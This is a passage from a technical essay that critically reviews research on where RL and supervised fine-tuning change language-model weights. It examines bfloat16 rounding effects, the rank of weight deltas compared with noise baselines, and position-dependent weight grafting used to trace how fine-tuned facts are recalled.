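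They tested this on the weights that RL had visibly changed. These included fewer principal weights and more small weights than expected by chance. Most of the principal weights that did change were also small. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern for principal weights in agents trained with RL for tasks such as web research and software engineering, and in models trained on human preferences.

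Zhu and colleagues also say that SFT targets principal weights, but here the evidence comes mainly from earlier fine-tuning methods that worked well when they trained only principal weights or directions. The overlap test would be almost useless for SFT. In one of the SFT models they measured, only 0.6% of the weights were unchanged, so the changed weights had to include nearly all the principal ones and nearly all the others.

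### What rounding alone predicts

Larger weights need larger changes to reach a new bfloat16 value, so fine-tuning will seem to avoid any set of weights that is larger than average, such as the principal weights.

The masks that Zhu and colleagues used in a later training experiment give an idea of how much larger. Half of the weights were principal, a mask of small weights contained 58.6% of all weights, and a mask of weights that were non-principal, small or both contained 74.0%. If both masks used the same set of small weights, 69% of the non-principal weights were small, compared with 48% of the principal ones.

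We can estimate the effect of rounding from this, using the same bell-curve assumptions as in the calculation of overlap between runs. If 22.6% of the weights changed, as in DeepScaleR, about 39% of the changed weights would be principal, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate does not include curvature. The overlap calculation overstated how concentrated the changes are in the smallest weights, so the true figure is probably somewhat closer to 50%.

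Rounding therefore predicts the direction of both results and much of their size. It also predicts the drop in overlap that Zhu and colleagues saw when they excluded small principal weights, because the remaining ones were larger. Showing that RL avoids principal weights as such would require comparing principal and non-principal weights of the same size, or measuring the deltas in FP32.

The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found within matrices are ambiguous in the same way. In the query, key and value matrices the changes cluster in certain rows, and in the output matrix they cluster in certain columns. Each of these rows and columns corresponds to a single coordinate inside an attention head. In one run the stripes were visible at step 240 and stayed in the same places at step 1,200, when many more weights had changed. The stripes may appear because RL updates some coordinates more strongly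 than others, but a row of unusually small weights would also show up as a stripe. Plotting each row's average weight size beside the stripes would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Training only some of the weights

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with RL while freezing all the weights outside a chosen mask. They built the masks from the pre-trained weights alone. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests:

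| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal, small or both | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 57.0 |

(The averages are calculated from the individual test scores. Three of the paper's own averages at 500 steps are up to 0.2 lower.)

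The principal half scored 1.6 points lower than the other half at both training lengths and was the worst mask overall. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. For example, the small weights did better than the 74% mask at 320 steps but worse at 500. The chosen 74% led the random 74% by 1.4 points at 500 steps, but almost all of that lead comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems.

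Rounding could also explain the weak result for principal weights. Changes to larger weights take longer to reach the bfloat16 copy, so a run that trains only those weights should start slowly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the principal-weight run did move away from the starting model more slowly than the others, and its gap to full training narrowed from 3.6 points to 3.1 with more steps. Repeating the comparison in FP32, or with a learning rate tuned for each mask, would show whether principal weights are worse for RL or their changes just take longer to appear.

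A second experiment used LoRA, which keeps the original matrix fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two narrow matrices. A variant called PiSSA starts those two matrices from the strongest patterns in the original matrix, so that training changes those patterns directly. Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods in RL, using several widths for the narrow matrices and several learning rates. PiSSA had no clear advantage, and at the higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier than LoRA's.

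They take this as further evidence that RL works badly along principal directions. However, PiSSA probably also takes larger effective steps. LoRA starts one of its two matrices at zero, so changes to the other have no effect at first, while both of PiSSA's matrices start at a substantial size. The larger steps could explain the earlier collapse, so a fair test would match the size of the resulting deltas.

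### Sparse changes with nearly full rank

A sparse delta can still use many of the patterns described above. The number of patterns with a non-zero singular value is the rank of the matrix, which has little to do with sparsity. A 1,000 × 1,000 delta with 0.01 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% sparse, but its rank is 1,000, the highest possible. A delta with 0.01 in every entry has a rank of one, even though it has no zeros.

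Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the average rank of the deltas in four RL models, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Method | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 99.8% |
| Eurus-2-7B | PRIME | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | 99.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 99.2% |

They conclude that RL changes a small set of weights that can still reach almost every direction, unlike LoRA, which restricts the change to a few directions.

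But almost any scattered set of changes would give this result. If training changed a random 1% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each row would contain about 41 changes, and the delta would almost certainly have full rank. Rounding can even turn a rank-one delta into a high-rank one. Suppose training adds 0.00003 to every weight in a matrix. After rounding to bfloat16, only the weights smaller than about 0.008 in magnitude have changed. These weights are scattered across the matrix, so the stored delta is sparse and has nearly full rank.

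Altaf showed in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (October 2026) that a delta's rank is informative only when compared with the rank of random noise. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and counted the singular values of each delta that were at least 1% as large as the largest. The count was 97% of the maximum possible, which is close to the 99.6% for pure noise, measured as the difference between two random initializations of the same model.

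Another measure, the stable rank, gives much more weight to the strongest patterns:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values are $\sigma_i$, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. If a delta has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, the count is 100, but the stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. For Altaf's fine-tuned model, the stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. Both measures are correct, but they differ because the delta has a few strong patterns and many weak ones, and the count mostly reflects the weak ones.

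The strong patterns do not mean that the model learned a skill. Altaf also found them after training on Wikipedia and on code, and they were strongest after training on text with its words in random order. DPO produced deltas of nearly the same shape whether the preference labels were real or half had been swapped at random. Even the difference between two unrelated trained models had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise.

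In published models, rounding to bfloat16 also adds weak patterns. Altaf estimates that these may account for much of the count in the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B. Mukherjee and colleagues computed their ranks with the same kind of count on bfloat16 models, without a noise baseline, so the ranks don't show that RL uses nearly every direction.

A baseline is also missing from the claim that RL preserves a matrix's main patterns while SFT distorts them. Zhu and colleagues found that the singular values and the strongest directions barely moved in RL and moved much more in SFT. For any small delta, though, this is guaranteed:

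$$|\sigma_k(W + \Delta W) - \sigma_k(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin \Theta_k \lesssim \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k(W) - \sigma_{k+1}(W)}$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the delta, and $\Theta_k$ is the largest angle by which the space of the $k$ strongest directions turns. In the 3 × 3 example, a delta whose largest singular value is 0.01 can move the singular value of 0.4 only to between 0.39 and 0.41, and can turn its direction by at most about 6 degrees. SFT deltas are usually several times larger than RL deltas, so they can shift singular values and turn directions further. One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons used SFT and RL models of similar mathematical ability, but it didn't match the size of the deltas.

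A model can be damaged even when the spectrum of its weights stays stable. Altaf added a random delta, as large as the real one, to a model's weights. The effective rank of the weights, a measure based on all their singular values, barely changed, but the model's score on GSM8K fell from 60% to 5%.

### Which components the model uses, and when

A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. A list of changed weights therefore can't show at which point in a sentence a change matters. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* addresses this with a mask that depends on the position $t$ as well as on the component $c$, such as the value matrix in block 12:

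$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_{c,\text{pre}} & \text{if } m_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_{c,\text{ft}} & \text{if } m_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The model processes one token at a time. Before each token, the program swaps in the fine-tuned weights of the chosen components, then restores the pre-trained ones afterwards. It keeps the attention cache from earlier tokens, so later positions can still use what the fine-tuned weights produced there.

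Activation patching, the more common method, replaces a component's output instead of its weights, as in the experiment on five attention heads described earlier. If researchers overwrite the model's whole internal signal at some point in the network, they remove everything that earlier layers put into it, so they can't tell whether a component retrieved a fact or merely passed it on. Swapping weights avoids this problem.

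The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights on about 10,000 short texts about invented films with real actors. They gave each model a sentence that named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's name. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The models performed almost as well as after full fine-tuning when they used fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer. When they used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at those two positions, accuracy was close to zero.

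The two positions correspond to two ways of retrieving a fact. In the "enrichment" route, the model adds information about the co-star to its representation of the first actor while processing the name, and pre-trained weights can extract that information later. In the "recall" route, the fine-tuned weights at the last token look up the answer without any new information in the representation of the name. One route was sometimes enough by itself, but other cases required both. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT2-XL and Pythia.

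The next experiment separated learning the facts from learning the format of the task. Language models that learn "A starred with B" generally can't complete the reverse, "B starred with A". The researchers therefore trained one model on both orders and another on only one, then tested both on the order missing from the second model's training. The second model had learned the sentence format but couldn't produce the answers.

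They then moved components from the first model into the second at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, moving the attention output matrices and the feed-forward layers recovered nearly the full effect, and moving them in only the last quarter of the blocks recovered most of it. Leaving out the output matrices clearly weakened the effect. The query, key and value matrices made little difference, since both models had already learned which tokens to attend to in sentences of this kind. When they started from the pre-trained model instead, recall also needed attention weights trained on the task, both at the first actor's name and at the last token.

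Position-dependent grafting shows more about the mechanism than a profile of changed weights does, because changes can be spread evenly over all the blocks while the ones that supply a particular fact act late in the network and at a single token. It also directly measures how the changes affect the answer, so rounding and weight size can't create a false pattern as they can in a map of changed weights.

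The evidence supports narrower conclusions than the maps suggest, because it covers SFT on simple facts in small models and the test sentences follow a few templates. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, the same two positions together still recovered nearly all the performance, but each route alone was weaker. Some mixtures of old and new weights also made a model favour common words such as "the", so a low score can mean that the mixture disrupted the model's predictions, rather than that the fact was missing.

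The components are also large, with millions of weights in a single matrix. A mask that selected individual weights at individual positions would connect this method to the sparse grafts. One could activate a graft of a few thousand weights only at the first name or only at the last token, and see whether it supplies the fact through one of the two routes or both.
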